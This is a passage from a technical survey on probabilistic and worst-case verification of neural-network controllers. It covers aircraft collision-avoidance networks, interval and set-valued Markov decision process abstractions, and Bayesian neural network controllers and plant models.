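| Transition or advisory gap above 0.005 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The network and the aircraft model are the same in every row, so the bound falls only because the calculation is tighter. Even with the boundaries between advisories resolved, the transition error alone could push the bound to 1. The last step quadrupled the computing time and lowered the bound by only 0.0037, probably because the initial splitting had already removed most of the policy error. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million of them, about 20 times as many as the finest partition in the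 table.

### The full model

With the intruder's vertical rate restored, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound with 40 seconds left was 0.0605, so under the stated model the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most about 6% for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

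The value 0.0605 comes from a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast, the own aircraft at 99 to 100 ft/s and the intruder, about 660 ft below it, at about 78 ft/s. This cell lies at the edge of the modelled range, and accelerating downward would take the own aircraft outside that range. The paper does not explain how the model handles such a step.

Katz and colleagues compared the bounds with two estimates made under the same aircraft model. For the first, they computed the collision probability for the original lookup table by ordinary value iteration with interpolation between table entries. For the second, they simulated the networks 1,000 times from each of various starting points. For two aircraft starting in level flight, the bound was at least as high as both estimates at every value of τ and stayed close to them. At a single starting point, 1,000 simulations are too few to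 measure small differences, because an estimate near 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The lookup table gives similar probabilities, so most of the 6% probably comes from the aircraft model, in which aircraft often accelerate the wrong way, and not from replacing the table with networks. The 6% is also for the worst starting state of an encounter, whereas aviation safety targets usually count failures per flight hour.

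Early in the work, the calculation also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy, which might otherwise have been easy to miss.

### The contrast with worst-case reachability

Earlier checks of VerticalCAS used the same kind of cells and the same verifier, but not probabilities. Julian and Kochenderfer started from every cell with 40 seconds left and repeatedly added all the cells the aircraft could reach next. If this never adds a collision cell, the system is safe for every pattern of accelerations within the assumed limits. Otherwise, the method reports a possible collision, however unlikely.

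A worst-case analysis of the random model of Katz and colleagues could not produce a useful answer. In that model, the own aircraft has some chance of accelerating upwards and some chance of accelerating downwards after every advisory. A pilot free to choose between the two could steer into a nearby intruder whatever the network advised, so every possible controller would count as unsafe in the worst case.

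Julian and Kochenderfer therefore assumed a much better pilot, whose acceleration after an alert stayed within δ of 12.2 or 13.4 ft/s² in the correct direction. They also assumed that the intruder stayed in level flight. With δ = 0, they proved a vertical separation of at least 390 ft at τ = 0. With δ = 5 ft/s², the proven minimum was 101 ft, just outside the collision region, and at δ = 6 the proof failed. Even at δ = 5, the pilot always accelerates in the correct direction at 7.2 ft/s² or more. The proof covers all later time, because the set of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds after τ reaches 0. Katz and colleagues' bound covers only the time up to τ = 0, although two aircraft flying side by side could remain close for much longer.

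Worst-case analysis can also show how a failure happens. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to react up to three seconds late, collisions became reachable. The network would order a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier order to climb, and would then reverse its advice repeatedly. With a rule that prevents a second reversal, collisions could again be proved unreachable.

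The first version of this work, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), also tested a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get over a hill. It proved that the car always reaches the top if disturbances stay below a quarter of full throttle. In simulations, the car still reached the top when disturbances of nearly half throttle always opposed the controller's push, so part of the gap between the proven and simulated limits came from the coarseness of the cells. Random disturbances of the same size had no visible effect on the longest time to the top in 10,000 runs.

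### Later checks of collision-avoidance networks

Collisions can also occur with perfect pilots. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied networks that give turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. They assumed exact sensors, an immediate response and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collisions, they still found specific encounters in which the networks fail to prevent a collision, which an upper bound of 6% cannot provide.

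Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, over unlimited time. They again assumed a level-flying intruder and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks were safe for two of the eight possible previous alerts and unsafe for the other six. In one case, the network reverses an order to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. This is consistent with the earlier safety proof because the networks differ and because the later analysis starts from any state in which a collision is still avoidable, including states that the network might never reach in a complete encounter.

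Many other checks cover only a single advisory. The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has 186 such checks, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) adds random inputs and bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network outputs "clear of conflict" when it should raise an alert. Neither models the aircraft's motion, so neither bounds the probability of a collision.

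### Few inputs and few noise outcomes

The cell method works here because the networks have only four inputs. In the worst case, the adaptive splitting produces the full uniform grid, whose number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to controllers that take images as input. The method also depends on the network verifier, and verifiers work best on small ReLU networks.

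The formula for P(c) requires finitely many noise outcomes because it assigns the whole probability of each outcome to one worst cell. Gaussian noise has infinitely many outcomes, and the chance of landing in a given cell then depends on where in the current cell the aircraft starts, so it can only be bounded by an interval. Replacing continuous noise with three values gives a different model. The 0.0605 bound does not cover an intruder that accelerates at g/4, since this model excludes that acceleration.

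The model also assumes that the network receives the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, whereas the real ACAS X uses a set of weighted estimates. When Julian and Kochenderfer added position errors of up to 5% to a similar system for turn advisories, verification took about 100 times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. In many cells, the network could then advise strong turns in either direction, so it might have kept reversing its advice until the aircraft collided.

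## Policies that choose at random, abstracted into interval Markov decision processes

Each collision-avoidance network gave a single advisory in each state, and the random accelerations that followed had the same probabilities throughout a cell. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning instead output a probability for each action, and the controller picks an action at random using those probabilities. They vary between states in the same cell, so the probability of moving from one cell to another has no single value. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an interval for each of these transition probabilities, which makes the abstraction an interval Markov decision process (IMDP).

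Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that a controller that knows the full state can be as safe as possible without choosing at random. Stochastic policies have other uses, such as breaking symmetries, handling partially observed states, and staying unpredictable to an opponent. PPO, which Žikelić and colleagues used to train their initial controllers, also produces stochastic policies.

### Faulty actions before random policies

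Bacci and Parker (2020) began with deterministic policies and faulty hardware in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole, the plant executed each action twice with probability 0.2. This probability is the same in every state, so an ordinary MDP is enough once the program cuts each cell into pieces where the network always picks the same action.

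To find these pieces, the method adds to the network a final layer whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive elsewhere. If the upper and lower bounds on this output over a piece have the same sign, the network either picks that action everywhere in the piece or never picks it there. Otherwise, the program halves the piece and checks each half.

The program then unfolded the MDP from the starting states for seven steps. The pendulum took about 50 minutes and needed up to 160,000 abstract states, and the cart-pole took about 30 minutes and needed up to 75,000. After 50 rounds of refinement, the pendulum's MDP had grown to about 225,000 states, and the program had found new starting regions with a failure bound of zero. The paper maps the bounds over the starting region but gives no single figure for the whole region.

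### The range of an action's probability

A stochastic policy usually gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(action a) = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_m))

where z_a is the score of action a and m is the number of actions. Suppose a toy policy has the score x for braking and −x for accelerating. In the cell from x = 0 to x = 0.5, the probability of braking rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

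For a real network, Bacci and Parker bound each score with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is on and 1 if it is off. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of these values, and the solver in effect searches all the patterns, so it finds the true range of each score, up to numerical error. For the action in the first section where interval bound propagation gave [−2, 1], this method would return the true range, [−1, 0]. However, the search can take exponential time.

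An action is most likely when its own score is at its highest and the others are at their lowest. Computing the probability bounds from the separate score ranges gives the exact interval in the braking example because the two scores move in opposite directions. If both scores were 5x, each action would always have probability 0.5, but the separate ranges would give an interval from 0.076 to 0.924.

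The printed formula for the upper limit uses one minus the lowest score of each other action, but it should use the lowest score itself. This looks like a misprint. In the braking example, the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.27, although the probability reaches 0.73.

If the interval for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the piece. It first samples 1,000 states, and if their probabilities differ by more than the threshold, it splits without running the slower optimisation. It cuts where this best separates states in which an action is likely from states in which it is unlikely. The samples only affect where the cuts go, so the final bound stays correct even if an unrepresentative sample makes the program slower.

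### Why solving the IMDP bounds the true probability

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) has a finite set of states, here the cells, and one or more choices in each. For each choice and successor state, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability. An imaginary opponent picks a choice and then any transition probabilities that lie within the limits and add up to 1.

In Bacci and Parker's version, each choice stands for one piece of the cell. The plant is deterministic, so each action takes a piece into one successor cell, which must cover every state the action can lead to from that piece. The bounds on the action's probability become the bounds on the probability of that transition.

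Let F_n(x) be the true probability of failing within n steps from state x, and let Q_n(c) be the highest failure probability that the opponent can achieve from cell c. The claim is that F_n(x) is at most Q_n(c) for every x in c. The proof is by induction:

- A cell counts as failing if it contains even one failing state, so the claim holds for n = 0 and whenever x has already failed.
- Suppose the claim holds for n − 1 steps. One option for the opponent is to pick the piece that contains x and the policy's actual action probabilities at x, which respect the limits and add up to 1. Each action takes x to a state in the corresponding successor cell, where the true failure probability is at most the value of Q_{n−1} for that cell. Averaging over the actions shows that this option gives at least F_n(x). The opponent's best option, Q_n(c), can only be higher.

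The proof in the paper's appendix instead lets the opponent set every transition probability to its upper limit. These limits can add up to more than 1, so the IMDP does not generally allow this choice, but using the true probabilities repairs the proof.

The only randomness in this model comes from the policy's choice of actions, whose probabilities are known exactly. The bound therefore does not depend on an assumed noise model, but it also does not cover wind or sensor errors. It no longer applies if the designer later makes the controller always take the most likely action, because that is a different policy.

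### One step of robust value iteration

Robust value iteration computes Q_n by working backwards, with the opponent choosing the probabilities at each step. Suppose one choice has three successors:

| Successor | Failure probability from there | Limits on the transition | Opponent's choice for the highest value | Opponent's choice for the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
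| B | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The lower limits add up to 0.55, so the opponent has 0.45 of probability left to distribute. To make failure as likely as possible, the opponent assigns it to the most dangerous successor first. A gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.2, and B gets the remaining 0.3, which brings it to 0.4. The failure probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. If the opponent starts with the safest successor instead, the failure probability is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.075.

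Sorting the successors is therefore enough for this step, without a general optimiser. Giving every successor its upper limit would produce a valid but looser bound of 0.28, because those probabilities add up to 1.5. The program repeats the calculation for every choice, keeps the highest result, and moves on to the next cell.

Bacci and Parker suggest that the lower value, here 0.075, could help guide refinement, but it is not generally a lower bound on the true failure probability. A cell that barely touches the unsafe set counts as failing, even if most of its states are safe.

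### Three learned policies

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons:

- A paddle can hit a bouncing ball or leave it alone, and the policy fails if the ball stops bouncing.
- A car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. It can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s², and it must not reach the car in front.
- A pendulum starts nearly upright and must stay within the range from which it can recover. It has three actions.

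Each run had a three-hour limit on a four-core computer, and most of the horizons are the longest that could be completed in that time. The table gives a selection of the results. Octagons can have diagonal sides as well as the axis-aligned sides of a box. Merging saves time by reusing an earlier cell whenever a new one lies inside it.

| Task | Steps | Cells | Threshold | Merging | Failure bound | Time |
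|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
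| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

Only the abstraction changes within a task, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.031 for cruise control comes entirely from a tighter calculation. Octagons gave tighter results than boxes with almost no extra computation, probably because they can record relations between variables, such as a small gap occurring only at low speed. More general shapes, chosen to follow the boundaries between actions, did worse than octagons, giving 0.47 with merging and a threshold of 0.33.

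The zero failure probability for the ball is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, so if the failure probability is exactly zero, no sequence of hits and pauses can make the ball stop within 20 steps, and any other policy would be equally safe over that time. Otherwise, the printed zero is a rounded value.

The cruise-control result depends heavily on its short horizon. The starting region allows a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 m/s. If both can occur together, the car closes in at 4 m/s and, even under constant braking, would need 8 metres to match the speed of the car in front. It would therefore reach that car after about 0.84 seconds whatever the policy did. The seven steps must cover less time than that, since the bound is below 1.

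### Intervals for continuous noise

The formula for collision avoidance required finitely many noise outcomes. Intervals remove this restriction because the abstraction needs only the lowest and highest probability of reaching each successor.

In the one-dimensional loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), where the noise w(k) has standard deviation 0.1, the probability of moving from the cell [0, 0.2] to the cell [0.4, 1) depends on the starting state. From x = 0, the mean of the next state is 0, so the noise must be at least four standard deviations above its mean, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. From x = 0.2, the mean of the next state is 0.1, so three standard deviations are enough, with probability 1.35 × 10⁻³. The probability increases steadily between these two states, so these values are the lower and upper bounds on the transition probability.

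The probability bounds are this close only because we know the closed loop is exactly 0.5x. Interval bound propagation puts the network's action between −0.1 and 0. Adding that range to x as though the two were independent places the mean anywhere between −0.1 and 0.2. This loose bound on the network widens the probability interval, which then runs from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.023.

A complete IMDP for this loop can be very small. It can reuse the cells of the piecewise-constant barrier, which were a middle cell with |x| below 0.5 and two outer cells, and treat the outer two as one. Ten rounds of robust value iteration then bound the failure probability from the middle cell at 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ from the barrier. The new bound is tighter because value iteration calculates the bound's actual growth at each step, while the barrier method has to allow for the largest growth at every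 step.

Keeping the outer cells separate would roughly double the IMDP's bound, because the opponent could then give both cells their highest probability at once, even though one reaches its highest probability only from a state near 0.5 and the other only from a state near −0.5.

### How the error grows with the horizon

An older kind of abstraction replaces each cell with one representative point and calculates ordinary transition probabilities from there. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, give the usual limit on its error:

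error ≤ N × H × L × η

Here N is the number of steps, H bounds how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state, L is the volume of the state space, and η is the largest distance from a state to its representative point.

For the one-dimensional loop, H is about 12.1 and L is 2. Keeping the error below 0.01 over ten steps requires η to be about 0.00004, which means roughly 24,000 cells for a single variable. Even then, the error would be far larger than the true failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Over 1,000 steps, the same accuracy would take a hundred times as many cells, and without a time limit the formula gives no guarantee.

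An IMDP has no separate error term because its intervals already contain the error. Its bounds never exceed 1, but they still loosen over time because the opponent can choose a new worst point in the cell at every step. In the small IMDP above, a state that has just drifted to 0.51 is treated from then on as if it were almost at 1. Bacci and Parker's method also needs more computation for long horizons, because it unfolds the IMDP from the starting states and each step can add new cells for every action.

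With a fixed grid, the horizon can be unlimited. Value iteration then starts from zero and rises towards the answer, but small changes between rounds do not prove that it is close. Wooding and Lavaei's tool, IMPaCT, uses interval iteration, which adds a second calculation that starts from one and falls. In the four-cell corridor from the first section, four rounds put the success probability from cell 1 between 0.742 and 0.768, and the true value is 0.762. The tool stops when the gap between the two calculations is small enough, which may never happen if a run can stay forever in a region that is neither target nor unsafe.

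### How the cells multiply with the dimension

A grid with m cells per variable has m^d cells for d variables, and its transition table can have the square of that number of entries. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) checked a temperature controller for two, three and four rooms with 12 cells per room. With one more state for everything outside the safe region, the grids had 145, 1,729 and 20,737 states, and ten rooms would need about 62 billion.

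IMPaCT spreads the work over many processor cores. For a smart building with seven state variables, it constructed the intervals within 24 hours on a computer with four server processors, but calculating the safety probabilities took more than another day. The grid had only 107,163 cells because five of the variables had 3 grid values each and the other two had 21. With 21 values for all seven, it would have 1.8 billion cells. For a test system with 14 variables, IMPaCT constructed the IMDP in 53 minutes, whereas an earlier tool, StocHy, did not finish in 24 hours.

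Adding processors reduces the time at best in proportion to the number of processors. Adding one variable with 21 values multiplies the number of cells by 21 and the number of possible transitions by 441.

The run times also don't measure the strength of the guarantees. The building problem is to compute the probability of staying in a bounded region forever under Gaussian noise, which is always zero, as shown in the first section. Wooding and Lavaei note that safety calculations over unlimited time often end with both bounds at zero, or with the uninformative range from 0 to 1.

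IMPaCT computes the bounds of each probability interval by numerical optimisation over the cell. If the optimiser stops at a local minimum that isn't global, the lower bound is too high and the result is no longer a proof. The tool can also compute a controller, as a table with one action per cell. None of its tests includes a neural network, and a neural controller would also require bounding the network's output in every cell.

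### Fixed probabilities for groups of cells

Separate limits on each successor's probability allow combinations that no real state produces, as the two outer cells of the small IMDP showed. Gracia and Lahijanian remove many of these combinations by dividing the noise into pieces of known probability. For each piece, the program finds all the cells that the next state could reach. The opponent can choose which of those cells the state lands in, but can't change the probability of the piece. They call the result a set-valued MDP.

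In their illustration, the noise has five pieces with probability 1/5 each. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. Suppose failure is certain from cells 1 to 3 and impossible from cells 4 to 6. The first two pieces always lead to failure, the last two never do, and the third might. The failure probability therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

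An IMDP built from the same pieces records only that cells 1 and 6 each have probability at most 1/5 and the other four at most 2/5. The opponent can put all the probability on cells 1 to 3, or all of it on cells 4 to 6, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Adding limits for overlapping pairs of neighbouring cells lowers the upper bound only to 0.8. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, no choice of groups of cells gives tighter limits than the set-valued version.

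The calculation is also simple. For a given action, the failure bound is

Σ_i p_i × (highest failure bound among the cells reachable under piece i)

where p_i is the probability of noise piece i. This is the formula of Katz and colleagues with pieces of a continuous distribution in place of the nine combinations of accelerations.

Gracia and Lahijanian computed controllers for a two-dimensional model of a wheeled robot and compared the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. The set-valued version, with 2,026 states, had a gap of 0.033 after less than two minutes, while the IMDP, with 5,626 states, had a gap of 0.048 after 19 minutes. On a harder robot model with three variables, the average certified success probability over 100 random starting cells rose from 0.479 to 0.707 when the noise was split into the finest pieces. Simulated success rates were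 around 0.9, so even the better bound was far from tight.

The lower bounds on these IMDPs' transition probabilities came from counting the noise pieces that must land in a cell, and the upper bounds from counting those that might. For additive Gaussian noise, a program can calculate the bounds directly, as in the one-dimensional loop. This gives a stronger kind of IMDP, which the proof does not compare with the set-valued version.

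The advantage grew with the number of rooms in the temperature problem, where the controller had to keep every room within its limits for 15 steps. With four rooms, the IMDP certified an average safety probability of 0.857 and the set-valued version certified 0.975, while no simulated run failed. The set-valued version used 0.54 GB of memory instead of 0.20 GB, and its value iteration took about seven minutes instead of one. The controller in that test was a lookup table. For a neural controller, the method would need only a region that contains all possible next states for each cell and noise piece, and bounds on the network's output can provide that region.

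## Loops that contain a Bayesian neural network

A stochastic policy runs one fixed network and samples an action from its output, whereas a Bayesian neural network (BNN) samples the weights. Each sample gives an ordinary network with a deterministic output. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights, chosen before seeing any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the data, which gives the posterior. The exact posterior is generally intractable, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a collection of sampled weight vectors that approaches the posterior as the collection grows. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, and scales better.

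A BNN can have two roles in the loop. As the controller, it makes the actions random, and the designer decides when to draw new weights. As a learned model of the plant, it replaces the unknown function f, and the spread of the posterior reflects how uncertain f remains given the data.

### Redrawing the weights or keeping them

The failure probability depends on how often the weights are drawn. Suppose a learned plant model has one uncertain weight, a drift b, and the loop is x(k+1) = x(k) + b. The posterior for b is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The loop starts at 0 and fails if |x| reaches 1 within ten steps.

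If b is drawn once and kept, the state after ten steps is 10b, so the loop fails whenever |b| is at least 0.1, which has probability 32%. If b is redrawn at each step, the drifts mostly cancel and the failure probability is about 0.2%. The two versions make the same predictions for a single step.

Redrawing the weights can also make failure more likely. Suppose 1% of a BNN controller's weight vectors cause an immediate crash from any state, and the rest never cause one. A controller that draws its weights once crashes with probability 1%, while one that redraws them at each of 50 steps crashes with probability 39.5%.

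A controller can draw its weights once or redraw them at every step, as long as the proof matches the design. For a plant, a single draw is usually more natural, because an unknown mass or friction coefficient does not change randomly from step to step. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless redraw the plant's weights at every step, which they describe as common in the literature. This keeps the process Markov. With fixed weights, earlier states would carry information about the weights, so a recursion over the current state alone would no longer work. Their certified bounds therefore apply to a plant whose weights are redrawn at every step, and the success probability for a plant with fixed but unknown weights may be lower.

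Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions, raise the same problem. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, warn that treating successive evaluations of the model as independent can seriously underestimate the uncertainty. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, call this independence assumption an error in earlier work. One remedy is to sample whole trajectories, each consistent with a single function, but the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that this becomes hard over long horizons.

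### Adding up boxes of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a way to bound the reach-avoid probability when the plant model is a BNN with added Gaussian noise. The method applies the backward recursion to the cells of a grid. For each safe cell outside the target, at each step, the program does the following:

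- It samples a weight vector from the posterior and widens it into a small box of weights.
- It bounds the policy's action over the cell, then propagates the cell, the actions and the weight box through the BNN together. It adds a noise range that contains 99% of the noise in each state variable.
- It accepts the weight box if every cell that the next state could reach has a bound of at least some threshold v.
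- After many samples, it adds up the posterior probability of the accepted boxes, without counting overlaps twice. The cell's new bound is this total times v, times 0.99 for each state variable.

In a one-dimensional example, the learned model is x(k+1) = w x(k) + v(k), where the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise v(k) stays within ±0.05 with probability 99%. The target is |x| ≤ 0.6, and the cell runs from 0.8 to 1. For weights between 0.3 and 0.55, the next state lies between 0.24 and 0.55 before noise and between 0.19 and 0.60 after it. These states are all in the target, so the program accepts this box of weights. The box has posterior probability 0.669, which gives the cell a bound of 0.669 × 0.99 = 0.662.

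The true probability is at least 0.837 everywhere in the cell. More boxes would recover the weights below 0.3, but not those just above 0.55. With weights just above 0.55, the system usually reaches the target from x = 1, but an unfavourable disturbance within the 99% range can make it miss.

Suppose that, from a cell further out, weights with posterior probability 0.9 lead only to cells with a bound of at least 0.662. The bound for this cell is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.662 = 0.590. Multiplying these numbers requires the weights at the two steps to be independent. If the weights stayed the same throughout the run, the program would have to find boxes of weights that succeed over the whole run and add up their probabilities at the end.

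### What the bounds were and how optimising the policy raised them

The 2021 experiments used neural controllers on simulated vehicles. For a puck steering to a target, the certified lower bound on the probability of success averaged 0.444, while 73.8% of simulated runs succeeded. Wicker and colleagues then trained the controller to increase this bound, which raised it to 0.960 and the simulated success rate to 98.6%. For a hovercraft, the bound rose from 0.668 to 0.971, although every simulated run had succeeded from the start. These averages cover starting states close to the target. For the largest system, a car with 25 state variables, they bounded only the probability that a single step does not move the car away from the target.

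The 2023 experiments used a point mass with two position and two velocity variables, a horizon of 50 steps, and a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. To optimise the policy, the program tried 100 actions in each cell at each step and kept the action with the highest bound. The policies in the table below are therefore lookup tables, although the method also accepts neural controllers.

| Obstacles | Policy | Simulated success | Average certified bound | States with a non-zero bound |
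|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Five, in a zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Five, in a zigzag | Optimised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 91.0% |

On the zigzag course, optimisation increased the number of certifiable states by a factor of 4.7. A state counts as certifiable if its bound is above zero, so the average bound, which rose by a factor of 3.8, is a better measure of safety. Simulated success rose much less, so much of these gains came from choosing actions that are easier to certify, such as ones that keep well clear of obstacles. Certification took about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, and optimisation took 8.

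The averages are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With four state variables, the noise factor is 0.99⁴ = 0.961 per step, so the bound is at most 0.961 for any state outside the target and at most 0.67 for a state ten steps away. Yet for the optimised policy with one obstacle, 80.8% of states have a non-zero bound, so an average of 0.789 over all states implies an average of 0.976 over those with a non-zero bound. Perhaps many of them lie in the target, the reported average leaves out uncertified states, or the experiments applied the noise factor differently.

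Deeper BNNs gave looser bounds in a separate test. The average bound fell from 0.811 with one layer to 0.621 with three. Using more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took 1.5 times the computation.

### Restricting a BNN controller to safe weights

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied BNN controllers that redraw their weights at every step, with a known, noise-free plant. Gaussian weights can take any value, so each draw has some small chance of producing a dangerous action, and this risk accumulates over unlimited time. To remove this risk, the method finds a box of weights around the posterior mean within which the loop is always safe, and the controller rejects any draw outside the box.

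The proof uses an invariant set, like the worst-case set for the one-dimensional loop, but with the weights in place of the disturbance. A second, ordinary network g defines the set as the states where g(x) ≥ 0. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no weights in the box may take the system out of the set. As with reach-avoid supermartingales, training alternates with verification until a solver proves that no violation remains.

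The mixed-integer linear programs of the previous section can treat both the weights and the states as unknown, even though they cannot handle products of variables. A ReLU neuron's output y is never negative, so if its outgoing weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.4y and 0.6y, and these bounds are linear in y. The network's inputs can be negative, so the encoding splits them into positive and negative parts. For a given piecewise-linear plant, this encoding introduces no approximation error.

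Because the proof covers every sequence of weights in the box, it also applies to a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them. The guarantee holds with certainty and for unlimited time, but only for the controller whose weights are restricted to the box. It also doesn't account for disturbances to the plant, which Lechner and colleagues leave to future work.

### How much of the posterior survives

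A box that looks wide for each weight can exclude almost the whole posterior. A range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 95.4% of a single weight's distribution, but the probability that 17 independent weights all fall within their ranges is 0.45. With half a standard deviation on either side and 97 weights, the probability is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹.

A program can still sample from such a box by drawing each weight separately and rejecting only the values outside that weight's range, but the resulting controller loses most of the variation the BNN learned.

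Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, combine many boxes of weights instead. They first fit a polynomial p(x) to the controller with mean weights. They then use a sum-of-squares program to search for the largest margin γ such that one barrier certificate proves safety for every action between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ. Finally, they sample boxes, as Wicker and colleagues do, and keep those for which the network's action stays within γ of p(x) at every state in the modelled region.

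The table compares the share of the posterior that each method keeps on three benchmarks, where σ is the standard deviation of a weight.

| System | Bayesian layers | Range of the single box | Posterior kept by the single box | Posterior kept by many boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | All but the first | 2σ | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Unstable linear system | All | 0.5σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.90 |
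| Pendulum | All but the first | 2σ | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All | 1.5σ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | All but the first | 2σ | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | All | 1.5σ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.95 |

The comparison is inexact because Zeng and colleagues work in continuous time and let the weights vary only continuously, whereas Lechner and colleagues allow new weights to be drawn at every time step. On six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, the many-box method kept between 95% and 98% of the posterior. Its definition of safety covers a trajectory only while the trajectory stays in the modelled region.

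The posterior probability of a safe weight set also gives a lower bound on the probability of safety for a controller that does not reject weights outside the set. If the controller draws its weights once from the full posterior and keeps them, a set with posterior probability 0.95 guarantees safety with probability at least 0.95, with no time limit. If it redraws them at every step of a discrete-time loop, the same set guarantees safety over 50 steps with probability at least 0.95⁵⁰, or only about 0.08.

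Some control loops use a BNN without this kind of proof. The controller in *BC-MPPI* (2025) generates many candidate trajectories and weights each by the BNN's estimate of the probability that the trajectory satisfies all the constraints. This reduced constraint violations in experiments. *BC-MPPI* suggests adding formal checks on the BNN and a switch to a verified backup controller.

### Whether a posterior probability is a frequency

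A bound computed from a BNN plant model partly measures belief about the plant, so a certified success probability of 0.95 need not mean that 95% of real runs succeed. That belief depends on the prior and the posterior approximation.

The drift example shows how much the prior can affect the probability of failure. Suppose measurements give an estimate of 0.08 for the drift b, with a standard error of 0.05, and the loop again fails within ten steps if |b| is at least 0.1. With a flat prior, which weights all values equally, the posterior probability of failure is 34%. With a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.05, the same measurements give 4.5%.

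Real BNNs show similar effects. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) studies prediction without a control loop. The measured share of safe outcomes changed with the prior, and in one comparison it was lowest with a Gaussian prior.

The inference method matters too. For the point mass with one obstacle, Wicker and colleagues obtained an average bound of 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference before they optimised the policy. They attribute the stronger guarantee under variational inference to its tendency to underestimate uncertainty. Each model had its own learned policy, which may explain part of the difference. After optimisation, the bounds were 0.789 and 0.762, respectively.

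The objection is much weaker for a BNN controller, because a computer draws the weights from a known distribution. The probability is therefore a frequency by construction, even if the posterior summarizes the training data poorly. The safe-weight proofs use the posterior only to choose which weights to check and to measure how many pass.

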